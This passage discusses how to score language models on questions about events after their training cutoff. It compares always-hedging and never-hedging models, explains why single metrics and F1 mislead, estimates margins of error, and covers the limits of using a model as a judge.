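| Score | Always hedges | Never hedges |
|---|---|---|
| False settlement | 0 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| False denial | 0 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Needless hedging | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Tense agreement | No verbs to score | 200 of 300 |
| Definite correct answers | 0 of 300 | 180 of 300 |

If the developer looked only at false settlement and false denial, the first model would seem perfect, although it is useless because it always hedges. If the developer counted definite correct answers, as FreshQA does, the second model would score much higher despite its 100 false settlements and denials. Averaging the three error rates gives 33% for both models, so it doesn't separate them. F1 doesn't help either. Doubt about the outcome is appropriate for the 200 unseen and pending events, so the first model has a recall of 1, a precision of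 two thirds and an F1 of 0.80.

The weight each error deserves depends on the product. Some needless hedging might be acceptable in a news service if it avoids presenting unresolved events as settled, but it might not be acceptable in a quiz app.

With 100 events in a group, a measured rate of 40% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The test could therefore distinguish the models in the table but not two models with rates of 40% and 45%. Even a model that made no false settlements in 100 attempts might have a true rate of up to 3%. Questions that depend on the same election provide less evidence than questions about separate events, because a model that is wrong about the election will probably get all of them wrong.

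Grading 3,600 answers by hand is slow, so most testers would use another language model as a judge. The judge in *AbstentionBench* agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample of answers. If a model's actual false settlement rate were 2%, a judge that was wrong 12% of the time could flag more correct answers than false settlements, so people would need to check every answer it flagged and a sample of the rest.

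The judge also has its own training cutoff. If its training text ended in June 2026, it might mistake "The Democrats won the House" for a false settlement. It should therefore only classify what each answer claims, such as whether the answer states an outcome or describes the event as still to come. An ordinary program can then compare that classification with the recorded dates.
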